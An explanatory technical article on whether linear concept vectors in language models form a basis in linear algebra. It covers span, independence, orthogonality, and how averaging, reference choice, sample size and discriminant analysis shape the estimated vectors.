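# Do linear concept vectors in language models form a basis?

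## Concept vectors and the definition of a basis

A concept vector is a list of numbers that represents one concept, such as honesty or the French language, inside a language model. Researchers compute these vectors from the model's internal activity. They use them to measure how strongly a text expresses a concept (reading) and to shift the model's output towards a concept by adding its vector to the model's internal state (steering). Both uses rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes concepts as directions in a high-dimensional space.

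A set of concept vectors is a basis if every internal state of the model can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The vectors then work as a coordinate system, and each state has a definite amount of honesty, of French and so on. Linear algebra has an exact test for whether a set of vectors is a basis. But concepts are related to each other. Synonyms overlap in meaning, antonyms oppose each other, and a dog is an animal, so it is not obvious whether concept vectors pass this test.

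Sets of concept vectors have become large. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 1,036 concepts that matter for AI safety in each of six models. Two other language models wrote about two million short stories, half showing a concept and half showing its opposite. Each vector is the difference between a model's average internal states on the two kinds of story. The team used each vector to retrieve at least one real chat or web text that a judging model accepted as a clear case of the concept, and steering worked for almost every concept. These tests took the vectors one at a time, so they don't show whether the 1,036 together form a basis.

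### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of d numbers for each token. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer updates the lists from the layer below. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six models just mentioned, has 32 layers and d = 4,096. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It marks a point in d-dimensional space, just as three numbers mark a point in a room.

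At the top of the stack the model has to produce the next token. Every token y in its vocabulary has an unembedding vector γ(y), again d numbers long. The model scores the token by the inner product of γ(y) with λ(x), the final activation for the text x: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the formula that turns these scores into probabilities:

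P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get actual probabilities one divides each exponential by the sum over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The model's preference for "queen" over "king" therefore depends on the activation only through its inner product with γ(queen) − γ(king). If γ(woman) − γ(man) points in the same direction, the activation's component along that direction determines both this preference and the one for "woman" over "man", so it makes sense to call the direction the concept vector for gender.

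This derivation holds only at the last layer. At earlier layers, the model processes the activation further before producing probabilities, and the case for directions is empirical. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the theory covers the final layer, while experiments mostly report the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. They list the reason for this mismatch as an open problem.

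### Word analogies

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported shared differences in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They found that king − queen roughly equaled man − woman. To test for this pattern with a question of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", researchers compute b − a + c and check whether the closest word vector, excluding those of a, b and c, belongs to the right answer. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) answered 75.0% of 19,544 such questions correctly, using 300-dimensional vectors trained on 42 billion tokens.

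More than half of that test's semantic questions (56.72%) concerned a single relation, countries and their capitals. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a larger test, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations, and GloVe vectors averaged 28.5% on it. The drop was, if anything, larger than the usual summary of 75% to under 30%, because the team trained its own GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4% on the older test.

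Accuracy also varied widely by relation. With embeddings built from word counts, Gladkova and colleagues got 77% for capitals, 33% for binary antonyms such as up and down, 16% for exact synonyms and 10% for animals and their categories (cat, feline). So one shared difference vector worked poorly for the very relations that raise the question of a basis. They left open whether the embeddings lacked these relations or subtraction was the wrong way to extract them.

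### Forms of the hypothesis

"Linear representation" has at least three meanings, which Park and colleagues distinguish. It can mean that word pairs differing in the same concept, such as king and queen, share a difference vector. It can mean linear readout, where a weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts the concept. Researchers usually fit such a readout, called a linear probe, on labelled examples. It can also mean steering by addition, where adding a vector to the activation changes one concept in the output without changing the others.

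These meanings involve different mathematical objects, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* by changing the coordinates of the activation space. If every activation h becomes Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, then a difference vector v becomes Av. A probe w has to become A⁻ᵀw, with the inverse transpose of A, so that its reading (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) still equals w·h. Both objects are stored as d numbers, but they transform differently. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims. The probes and the steering vectors for the same list of concepts are therefore two sets of vectors, and anyone who says "the concept vectors form a basis" has to say which set they mean.

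The talk of coordinates comes from yet another formulation. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the activation for a text as a weighted sum,

activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where aᵢ is the vector for concept i and zᵢ is the amount of that concept in the text. They keep this apart from a further claim, that a linear probe can recover each amount from the activation. It is a sensible separation, because nothing in the sum makes the amounts unique. Two different recipes may produce the same activation, and then no probe, linear or otherwise, can tell which recipe the model used unless some other rule excludes one of them (for example, that only a few amounts differ from zero).

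In their survey, Lee and colleagues use Lewis Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. The strong version holds that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak version holds that some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as the days of the week and the months of the year, which language models arrange in circles that take two dimensions. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that the failing feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore question whether the weak version should be called a hypothesis.

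They propose that a claim must name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. How the feature is defined can change the result, as researchers found when they trained probes on a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes on the same model for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%, at the fourth of seven layers. The survey adds that a claim should specify whether a linear function can extract the feature or the model itself uses it to produce its output, since a successful probe shows only that the feature can be extracted.

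A claim about a basis needs the same four labels plus the list of concepts, because a basis is a property of a whole set. Even the strong version would not guarantee a basis, because every concept could have a direction while those directions overlapped or repeated each other. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the hypothesis does not imply that every concept has a unique orthogonal direction.

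### Span, independence, orthogonality

Three invented vectors in three dimensions are enough for all the definitions:

- formality = (1, 0, 0)
- politeness = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- past tense = (0, 0, 1)

The span of a set of vectors is the set of all weighted sums of its members, with negative weights allowed. The formality and politeness vectors together span the plane of points whose third entry is zero. Adding the past-tense vector extends the span to the whole space.

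A set of vectors is linearly independent if no member is a weighted sum of the others. Textbooks use an equivalent definition, that a weighted sum of the members is zero only when all the weights are zero. The three vectors above are linearly independent. *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) gives the standard definition of a basis as a linearly independent set that spans the space. Because the set spans the space, every point is a weighted sum of its members, and because the set is independent, the weights are unique. For instance, the activation (2, 3, 5) is −2 × formality + 5 × politeness + 5 × past tense, and no other weights produce it.

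If we replace past tense with a vector called deference, (0, 1, 0), the new set is linearly dependent, because deference equals (5 × politeness − 4 × formality) / 3. The activation (0, 3, 0) can then be written as 3 × deference or as 5 × politeness − 4 × formality, and weighted averages of these two give infinitely many other descriptions. The coefficient of formality is 0 in the first and −4 in the second, so a researcher can't use this set to determine how formal the text is.

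Two vectors are orthogonal if their inner product is zero, which in ordinary geometry means a right angle. To see all pairs at once one writes the inner products in a table, the Gram matrix. For the original three vectors it is:

| | formality | politeness | past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| formality | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| politeness | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| past tense | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Because all three vectors have length 1, each entry of the Gram matrix is also the cosine of the angle between the corresponding vectors. The entry for formality and politeness is 0.8, so those vectors are about 37 degrees apart. The determinant of a Gram matrix is zero exactly when the vectors are linearly dependent. Here it is 0.36, so the three vectors are independent. If deference replaces past tense, the determinant is 0, so formality, politeness and deference are dependent.

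Although the set is a basis, the overlap between its vectors means that inner products can give the wrong coordinates. The inner product of (2, 3, 5) with formality is 2, but its formality coordinate is −2, so a researcher who uses the inner product to read the coordinate gets the wrong sign. For past tense, which is orthogonal to both other vectors, the inner product and coordinate are both 5. Inner products are guaranteed to give every coordinate only when all the basis vectors are orthogonal to one another and have length 1.

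### Four claims

People who say that concept vectors form a basis may mean any of four claims. The table states them for k vectors in a d-dimensional space. Its last column applies to a change of coordinates by an invertible matrix, like the one Yao and colleagues use.

| Claim | Condition | Gram matrix | After a change of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vectors are independent | No vector is a weighted sum of the others | Determinant not zero | Still true |
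| They are a basis of their own span | Same as above | Same as above | Still true |
| They are a basis of the whole space | Independent, and k = d | Determinant not zero, d rows | Still true |
| They are an orthogonal basis of the whole space | As above, and every pair has inner product zero | Zero everywhere off the diagonal, d rows | Usually false |

A set of concept vectors is linearly independent exactly when it is a basis of its own span, because any set spans its own span. Describing the set as a basis of its span is still useful because it makes clear that independence gives unique coordinates only to activations inside that span. An activation outside the span has a remainder that no linear combination of the concept vectors can reproduce.

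Researchers estimate concept vectors from finite samples, and a little noise makes almost any set of up to d vectors linearly independent, so passing the test for independence means little. Suppose noise turns deference into (0, 1, 0.001). The set {formality, politeness, deference} is now formally a basis of the three-dimensional space, but describing the point (0, 0, 1) takes about 1,333 units of formality, −1,667 of politeness and 1,000 of deference, and a new sample would change these numbers completely. A useful answer therefore has to include a measure of how far the vectors are from being dependent.

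The claim that concept vectors form a basis of the whole space is much stronger, and some of the theory assumes it. Park and colleagues prove that their reading vectors and steering vectors match under the causal inner product, which makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently of each other. The theorem assumes that for any concept there are d − 1 others that can vary independently of it and whose vectors, together with its own, form a basis of the whole space. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, each concept would need 4,095 others. Park and colleagues did not produce such a list. Computing the inner product from concept vectors would have required very many of them, which they called infeasible, so they used statistics of the vocabulary instead.

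Unlike the other properties, orthogonality depends on the choice of inner product. In their audit of common measurements, Yao and colleagues find that any invertible change of coordinates preserves exact rank (the number of independent directions) and span, but only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve angles and orthogonality. Any basis can be made orthogonal by applying the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the basis vectors. In three dimensions, this maps the vectors to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A report that concept vectors are orthogonal is therefore informative only if the researchers had an independent reason for choosing that inner product.

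Shifting the origin can also make linearly dependent vectors independent. For example, (1, 0) and (2, 0) are dependent, but adding (0, 1) to both gives (1, 1) and (2, 1), which are independent. Difference vectors don't change when the origin shifts, because the shift cancels in the subtraction.

### Counting concepts against dimensions

A basis of a d-dimensional space has exactly d members, so counting the concept vectors is sometimes enough to show that they don't form one. Any set of more than d vectors is linearly dependent, whatever the concepts are and however carefully someone estimated the vectors. To see why, consider which weights make the weighted sum of d + 1 vectors zero. Each coordinate gives one equation, so there are d equations for d + 1 unknown weights, with zero on every right-hand side. Such a system always has a solution in which some weight is not zero. Fewer than d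 vectors can't span the space, because k vectors span at most k dimensions.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the 1,036 vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues can span at most about a quarter of the 4,096 dimensions, so they cannot be a basis of the whole space. They may still be a basis of their own span if they are linearly independent, which cannot be determined from their number alone.

Other collections have more vectors than the activation space has dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) contrasts the naive picture, in which each feature has its own axis of the activation space, with the millions of features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activations have far fewer dimensions than that. If each of those features has its own direction, the directions are linearly dependent and cannot form a basis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) concludes more generally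 that a model that linearly represents more concepts than it has dimensions must store them in superposition, along directions that are not all orthogonal.

The number of directions does not determine the angles between them. *Representational Capacity* infers that so many features must sit nearly at right angles to each other, but a million directions could all lie in a narrow cone. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) correctly draws the weaker conclusion that does follow from the count: with more nonzero directions than dimensions, at least one pair is not orthogonal.

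Removing the right vectors from a dependent set always leaves an independent set with the same span. In the example above, removing any one of formality, politeness and deference would work. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one of these options, so the resulting basis depends partly on the researcher's choice.

### Related meanings and dependent vectors

Relatedness, orthogonality and linear dependence are not interchangeable. Relatedness concerns the meanings of concepts, orthogonality concerns a pair of vectors under a given inner product, and linear dependence concerns a whole set of vectors.

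Overlap in meaning is easy to confuse with linear dependence. *To Be or Not To Be* (2025), a preprint that proposes vector spaces as a framework for ontology, notes that the members of a basis should be independent and claims that most everyday adjectives clearly are not. Its example is colour, which suits the argument because colour space has only three dimensions, so any fourth colour is a weighted sum of three independent ones. But an activation space with thousands of dimensions can contain thousands of concept vectors that are linearly independent even though the concepts overlap heavily in meaning.

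The vectors for two synonyms might have a cosine of 0.99 and point in almost the same direction, but they are still linearly independent because neither is a multiple of the other. Three vectors with a cosine of 0.99 between every pair are also independent. By contrast, three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are dependent because they sum to zero, even though the cosine between each pair is only −0.5. Checking cosines pair by pair can therefore suggest dependence where there is none, or miss it where it exists. Overlap also doesn't always prevent a probe from measuring a concept accurately. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not orthogonal, but a probe for each concept that is orthogonal to the other concept's vector recovers both amounts exactly.

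Some relations in meaning do produce linear dependence. If king − queen = man − woman held exactly, then king − queen − man + woman would be zero, and the four word vectors would be dependent. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) gives a small example with man at (−1, −1), woman at (−1, 1), king at (1, −1) and queen at (1, 1), so that queen − woman + man equals king. Word vectors get closer to being dependent, and so to failing as a basis, as analogies like this hold more precisely. A concept vector for gender, by contrast, would be the single difference that both pairs share, and the set of concept vectors would include it only once.

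A list of concept vectors can also be linearly dependent because of which concepts it includes. The vector for hot minus cold is the negative of the vector for cold minus hot, so a list that includes both is dependent in any model. If the dog vector is the animal vector plus a part specific to dogs, then the dog and animal vectors are independent, but adding the dog-specific part as a third vector makes the list dependent.

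Whether synonyms, antonyms or categories prevent concept vectors from forming a basis in a real model therefore depends on the particular vectors and how someone made them. Scherbakov and colleagues found that a concept's name does not determine its direction, because contrasting the same concept with a different opposite gives a different vector. They treat the pair of concept and opposite as the unit.

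## Estimating concept vectors by averaging activations

The simplest way to compute a concept vector is to average. A researcher collects texts that express the concept, runs them through the model, averages the activations and subtracts another average as a reference:

v = μ(concept) − μ(reference)

Here μ is a mean activation. If the reference is the mean over a whole collection of texts, v is a centred centroid. If it is the mean over texts that lack the concept or express its opposite, v is a difference-in-means vector. The researcher must still make several choices, some of which cause the vectors to be linearly dependent regardless of what the model has learned.

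### Examples, layers and tokens

The examples can be single words in a fixed prompt, sentences or whole stories. The researcher also has to pick a layer, and a test of linear independence needs the same layer for every concept. Steering researchers often compute a candidate vector for each layer and token position and then choose one, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes. This is reasonable for a single concept. But if the honesty vector comes from layer 12 and the French vector from layer 20, a weighted sum of the two doesn't describe an activation at either layer, even though both vectors have d entries.

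The estimate also depends on which token positions the activations come from. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used the prompt "Tell me about {word}." and took the activation at the last token before the model's reply. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) instead averaged activations over the tokens of the word itself. It studied early layers, where the model has not yet moved much information about the word to later positions. Before the first layer, the last token of the prompt is the same for every word, so its activation contains no information about the concept.

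### Three references for one word

Subtracting a reference is necessary because activations are not centred on zero. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation from a set of example texts as

activation = αf + b + noise,

where f is the vector for what the texts have in common, α is its amount, and b is an offset that all activations of the model share. If the noise averages out over many examples, the mean approaches a multiple of f plus b, and b is large. Subtracting the mean over a sample of ordinary training text removes it.

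They tested this on stories from three genres in GPT-2 XL by listing the five tokens with the highest inner product with each vector. Without subtraction, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all gave the same list: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With subtraction, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering". Subtraction also helped with vectors meant to trigger a task, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15 of GPT-J-6B, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7%, though accuracy did not improve at every layer.

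Subtracting any reference that contains the shared offset b removes b, but what else it removes depends on the reference. As an invented example, suppose that three coordinates of an activation represent how pleasant, how agitated and how emotional a text is, and that b has already been removed. Texts about calm average (2, −2, 3) and texts about anxiety average (−2, 2, 3). A collection of emotion texts, many of them about sadness and shame, averages (−2, −1, 3), and neutral words average (0, 0, 0).

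| Reference | Mean of the reference | Vector for calm |
|---|---|---|
| Global mean of the emotion texts | (−2, −1, 3) | (4, −1, 0) |
| Neutral words | (0, 0, 0) | (2, −2, 3) |
| Opposite concept (anxiety) | (−2, 2, 3) | (4, −4, 0) |

The calm vectors computed relative to the global mean and to neutral words have a cosine similarity of only 0.59. The first mostly represents pleasantness, while the second largely represents being emotional at all, which applies equally to anxiety. Only the third vector isolates the contrast between calm and anxiety.

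Scherbakov and colleagues raise this objection to the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic computed in 2026. Those vectors came from stories written by a language model. For each emotion, the mean activation for all the other emotions was subtracted from the mean for that emotion. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that, because most of the other emotions are negative, the calm vector largely follows the general axis from negative to positive feeling, and that its interpretation shifts when the list of emotions changes.

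Using a neutral set avoids the dependence on the list. Wybitul and colleagues subtracted the mean of 100 baseline words, ranging from "gondola" to "knowledge". *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses a similar set-up, with 99 baseline words and the prompt "Here is a word:". The vectors still depend on the baseline words, but changing the baseline moves all of them by the same amount, so the difference between the calm vector and the anger vector stays the same. Switching from a neutral set to the global mean also leaves this difference unchanged.

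When the reference is the opposite concept, each vector has a different reference, and the researcher has to decide which examples belong on each side. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) computed one vector for valid minus invalid arguments and another for true minus false statements. They sorted the examples by the model's answers rather than the correct ones because they wanted to know what the model treats as valid. In two models, the cosine similarity between the two vectors, averaged over layers, was between 0.53 and 0.64.

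Sorting by the model's answers could have created some of this overlap. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions, but only 2% of those with false ones. Its "valid" group therefore contained too many true conclusions, and part of the difference between true and false statements ended up in the validity vector. But this can't be the main explanation, because with step-by-step reasoning the bias almost disappeared in the other model, Qwen3-14B, and the cosine was still at least 0.53.

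### Averaging over synonyms

A concept vector can also be an average over several words. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) takes these words from WordNet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms, with one set for each meaning. The set for the first meaning of "car" contains "car", "automobile" and "auto", and the multilingual version adds words such as the Spanish "coche". For words that consist of one token, the method averages the synonyms' unembedding vectors, rather than activations, and subtracts the mean over the vocabulary.

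The justification for averaging assumes that each token's unembedding vector, minus the vocabulary mean, is a weighted sum of concept vectors. If n tokens share one concept, averaging preserves its contribution, while the contributions of all other concepts shrink in proportion to 1/√n. But this requires the other concepts to vary independently from word to word, and synonyms usually have several concepts in common. "Car", "automobile" and "auto" are all nouns and all refer to vehicles. Adding more synonyms doesn't remove these shared concepts, so the centroid for "car" will overlap with the one for "truck" because both contain the noun and vehicle concepts.

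Valois and colleagues state that concept vectors are not a basis because concepts are interdependent. They infer this interdependence from the several ways people can group words, for instance as synonyms or as antonyms. Related meanings alone don't make vectors linearly dependent, but the conclusion does follow from their separate assumption that a model represents many more concepts than its space has dimensions.

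In most models, less than 1% of the dictionary forms in the multilingual WordNet are single tokens. Averaging the token vectors of a multi-token word would lose their order, which can matter. In the Gemma 2 models, the tokens "ad" and "mit" form "admit", while "mit" and "ad" form "mitad", Spanish for "half". The Frame Representation Hypothesis therefore treats a word as a frame, an ordered list of linearly independent token vectors.

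The centroid of several words is then itself a frame, which Valois and colleagues call a Concept Frame. They define it as the frame with the smallest total squared distance to the words, and compute it in three steps:

1. Fill up the shorter words with zero vectors until all words have the same number of positions.
2. Add the words together position by position.
3. Decompose the resulting matrix (adjusted for the chosen inner product) as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and keep UVᵀ.

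Dropping Σ turns the sum into a set of orthogonal unit vectors. A Concept Frame is therefore not a plain average, and its vectors are orthogonal by construction.

Valois and colleagues found that the token vectors within a word were linearly independent for over 99% of the words they examined in the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families. Three or four vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always independent, and independence within a word is not evidence about whether the frames for dog, cat and animal are independent of one another. They also checked that words project positively onto the frames of their own concepts while random frames do not, but this check is partly circular because each word had helped to determine the frame.

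A word with several meanings appears in several WordNet entries, but its tokens have the same unembedding vectors in every entry. If two entries list exactly the same words, their centroids are therefore identical, and any set of vectors that includes both is linearly dependent.

### Dependences that averaging creates

Identical centroids are an extreme case of dependence that comes from the examples and not from the model. A more common case arises when a researcher reuses the examples of narrow concepts for a broader one. Suppose there are 30 texts about dogs and 10 about cats, and all 40 serve as examples of pets. The sum of the 40 activations is the sum for the dogs plus the sum for the cats, so

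μ(pet) = [30 μ(dog) + 10 μ(cat)] / 40 = 0.75 μ(dog) + 0.25 μ(cat).

The three centroids are linearly dependent in every model and at every layer, even in a model with random weights. Subtracting the same reference from all three preserves this dependence, because the coefficients 0.75 and 0.25 add up to 1, so the reference cancels. These coefficients are each animal's share of the example texts. With 20 texts about dogs and 20 about cats, they would both be 0.5, so the pet vector would change even though the model stayed the same.

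If the pet centroid is computed from 40 new texts about dogs and cats in the same proportion, it will differ from the weighted mean of the dog and cat centroids only because of sampling noise, and the difference will shrink toward zero as the number of texts grows. Estimating the broader concept requires separate examples, such as texts about keeping pets that don't name any particular animal. If the pet vector is still close to a weighted mean of the dog and cat vectors, that is a finding about the model.

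Another dependence appears when categories partition the data, so that each text belongs to exactly one of them. Let M be the mean over all N texts, and let category i have nᵢ texts with mean μᵢ. Then

n₁(μ₁ − M) + n₂(μ₂ − M) + … + nₖ(μₖ − M) = (n₁μ₁ + … + nₖμₖ) − NM = 0,

because n₁μ₁ + … + nₖμₖ and NM are both the sum of all the activations. The k centred centroids therefore span at most k − 1 dimensions. For the 30 dogs and 10 cats, the centred dog centroid is 0.25 times (dog − cat) and the centred cat centroid is −0.75 times (dog − cat), so both lie on one line. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the reference is the mean of the class means, which gives every class equal weight, and there the centred class means add up to zero without any weighting by size.

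Some references that look different lead to the same result. Subtracting the mean of all the other concepts, as in the Anthropic emotion vectors, gives

μᵢ − (mean of the other k − 1 means) = k/(k − 1) × (μᵢ − mean of all k means).

Each vector is a scaled version of the centred one, so these vectors also add up to zero. The same holds, with slightly different factors, for the difference in means between one category and all the remaining texts in a partition. Rescaling every vector to length 1 changes the weights in the sum, but the vectors stay linearly dependent. They also stay dependent if the same direction is projected out of all of them.

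Linear dependence is hard to detect from cosines when there are many categories. If k vectors of equal length add up to zero, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(k − 1). For three vectors that is −0.5, as with three arrows 120 degrees apart. For 100 vectors it is about −0.01, so a researcher who looked only at the average would think the set was nearly orthogonal, although the vectors are exactly linearly dependent.

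Dropping one category removes the linear dependence and loses no information, because the remaining vectors determine the dropped one. Another option is to use a reference r from outside the set. The weighted sum of the vectors is then N(M − r), which is zero only if r equals M. The extra dimension this adds is the direction M − r, which every vector shares. In the example with calm and anxiety, this direction is mainly the difference between emotional and neutral text. If the outside reference closely resembles the set, M − r is short and the vectors remain nearly dependent.

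*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed 500 concept vectors in a Gemma 3 model with 5,376 dimensions, using a separate set of 100 common nouns as the baseline. The average cosine between pairs of vectors was 0.032, which mostly indicates that the baseline nouns lie near the middle of the concepts. This small average doesn't mean that the typical pair is nearly orthogonal, because the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.281, about twenty times that expected for random directions in the same number of dimensions.

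Difference-in-means vectors have their own exact dependences. One is the reversed pair, such as hot − cold and cold − hot. Another arises when the same example sets appear in several pairs, since

(hot − warm) + (warm − cold) = hot − cold.

Ten sets of examples yield 45 pairs but at most nine linearly independent difference vectors. If separate examples are collected for each pair, the exact linear relations between these vectors no longer hold. But as in the pets example, the vectors would still be close to dependent if the new samples were the same kinds of text.

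### The Feature Stories dataset

Scherbakov and colleagues built their 1,036 vectors in a way that avoids these exact dependences. They took the idea of using generated stories from Sofroniew and colleagues, but replaced the mean of other concepts with a named opposite for each concept. Every pair has its own stories, and no vector uses the mean of the whole set. They include the reversed vectors only where they are useful, such as in a map of 2,072 points that shows every vector and its negative.

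A person writes only a one- or two-sentence description of each pair. For "genuine goal pursuit" against "reward hacking", the description is of one agent that works towards the intended objective and another that exploits the reward system for credit. A generating model then invents a setup and writes two stories from it, one for each side, or "pole". The stories have the same characters, language and genre, so their shared topic and style cancel in the subtraction. This is the main advantage over writing the stories for each concept separately.

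For each pair, two models each generated ten setups for every combination of five languages and ten genres. That gives 5 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 1,000 stories per pole and 2,072,000 in all. The stories cost about $500 to generate, and the team released them as Feature Stories.

To compute a vector, the team runs each story through the model and averages the activations over all tokens after the first 50. The team then averages these story means within each pole, so a long story counts no more than a short one. They do this separately for each layer of the six models.

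The stories don't always have to stand alone in the prompt. The team tried five formats, including one that presented the story as an assistant's reply to a request, and the mean cosine between vectors from different formats was between about 0.90 and 0.98. Vectors for "comforting vs tormenting" barely changed between formats. Pairs about the form of a response, such as "verbosity vs terseness", were among the most sensitive to format.

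Matched stories can still differ in vocabulary. In the English stories for "admitting error vs hiding error", the word "sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 stories about admitting error and in none of those about hiding it, so the vector might represent a few words rather than the concept. The team checked this on ten pairs by replacing the 30 most distinctive words on each side with fillers such as "thing" and "place". At the middle layer the team reports in detail, eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. For "utilitarian push" the cosine fell to 0.78, so vocabulary had contributed more to that vector.

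### How many examples a vector needs

Averages over few examples are noisy. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that if the concept examples stay fixed and the researcher draws N random reference examples, the total variance of the difference vector is the variance of a single reference example divided by N. The concept examples also add error, which more reference examples can't reduce.

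Scherbakov and colleagues measured the effect of sample size in two ways for three of their models. First, they computed a vector from a small sample and used it to classify stories outside the sample. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a random story from the concept side scores higher than a random one from the opposite side (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Second, they computed another vector from an independent sample and took the cosine between the two vectors. The table gives the range of the medians.

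| Stories per pole | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 (two halves of the full set) | not given for the halves | 0.994–0.995 |

A vector estimated from eight stories per pole already classifies well, but its direction is still very uncertain. If each estimate is the true vector plus an independent error, the cosine between two estimates is roughly the share of their squared length that comes from the true vector. A cosine of 0.39 to 0.47 then means that more than half of the squared length is noise and that each estimate is about 50 degrees from the true direction. Classification still works because the noise is spread over thousands of dimensions, most of which matter little for any particular story, while the part along the true direction separates the two poles every time.

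If the noise falls as 1/N, the cosine should be about 1/(1 + c/N) for some constant c. A cosine of 0.43 at N = 8 gives c ≈ 11, which predicts 0.92 at N = 128, within the measured range. At N = 500 the formula predicts 0.98, but the measured cosine is higher, at 0.994, probably because the sampling differed. The small samples drew the two poles independently, whereas the halves kept each story with its counterpart, so noise from the shared setup could cancel.

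The cosine is the measure that matters for whether the vectors form a basis, because noise alone would almost certainly let 1,036 vectors, each estimated from eight stories, pass an exact test of linear independence. At 500 stories per pole, noise accounts for less than 1% of a vector's squared length, but a small error can still matter if the true vectors are close to linearly dependent.

Some concepts need more examples than others. Estimates converged most slowly for pairs whose two sides use similar words, and "egoism vs altruism" and "truthfulness vs lying" were among the slowest 5% in all three models. Using the same number of examples for every concept therefore leaves some vectors much less certain than others.

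Averaging more examples of the same kind doesn't remove all the variation in a concept vector. Scherbakov and colleagues used stories generated by two models and computed separate vectors from each model's stories. Each vector classified the other model's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998, yet the median cosine between them was only about 0.87. Sampling noise can't explain the gap, because each vector was computed from 500 stories per pole, the same number as the random halves that agreed at 0.994. The vectors must therefore also reflect systematic differences between the two models' writing.

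Braun (2026) found something similar for steering in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Using 36 datasets, he computed vectors for the same behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt. The vectors had different directions but steered about equally well. A vector can therefore pass tests of both reading and steering even though its direction depends on the choice of examples. Averaging over several generators or prompt types reduces the influence of each, but the result still depends on the mixture.

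## Estimating concept vectors with covariances, classifiers and likelihoods

A difference-in-means vector depends only on the centres of two groups of activations. It ignores how the activations spread around those centres, and the spread is often much larger in some directions than in others. Other estimators use the spread, or fit a classifier or a probability distribution, and can produce a clearly different vector from the same examples.

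Eight invented activations in two dimensions are enough to compare them:

- with the concept: (7, 3), (1, −3), (5, −1), (3, 1)
- without the concept: (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1)

The group means are (4, 0) and (0, 0), so the difference-in-means vector is (4, 0). Both groups have the same spread around their means, mostly along the diagonal where both coordinates increase together.

### Linear discriminant analysis

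Linear discriminant analysis looks for the direction w along which the group means are far apart compared with the spread inside the groups. It maximises

[w·(μ₊ − μ₋)]² / wᵀ(Σ₊ + Σ₋)w,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means with and without the concept. Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, which record how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The solution is

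w = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

with λ = 0. Researchers add a positive multiple λ of the identity matrix I when they have few examples.

In the example, both covariance matrices have rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and the discriminant with λ = 0 points along (5, −4), 39 degrees from the difference in means. The second coordinate has the same mean in both groups, but it rises and falls with the noise in the first, so subtracting part of it from the first coordinate cancels some of that noise. The groups overlap along the difference in means, where the first coordinates are 7, 1, 5 and 3 for the activations with the concept and 3, −3, 1 and −1 for the others. The inner products with (5, −4) range from 11 to 29 for the first group and from −9 to 9 for the second, so a threshold of 10 separates the groups perfectly.

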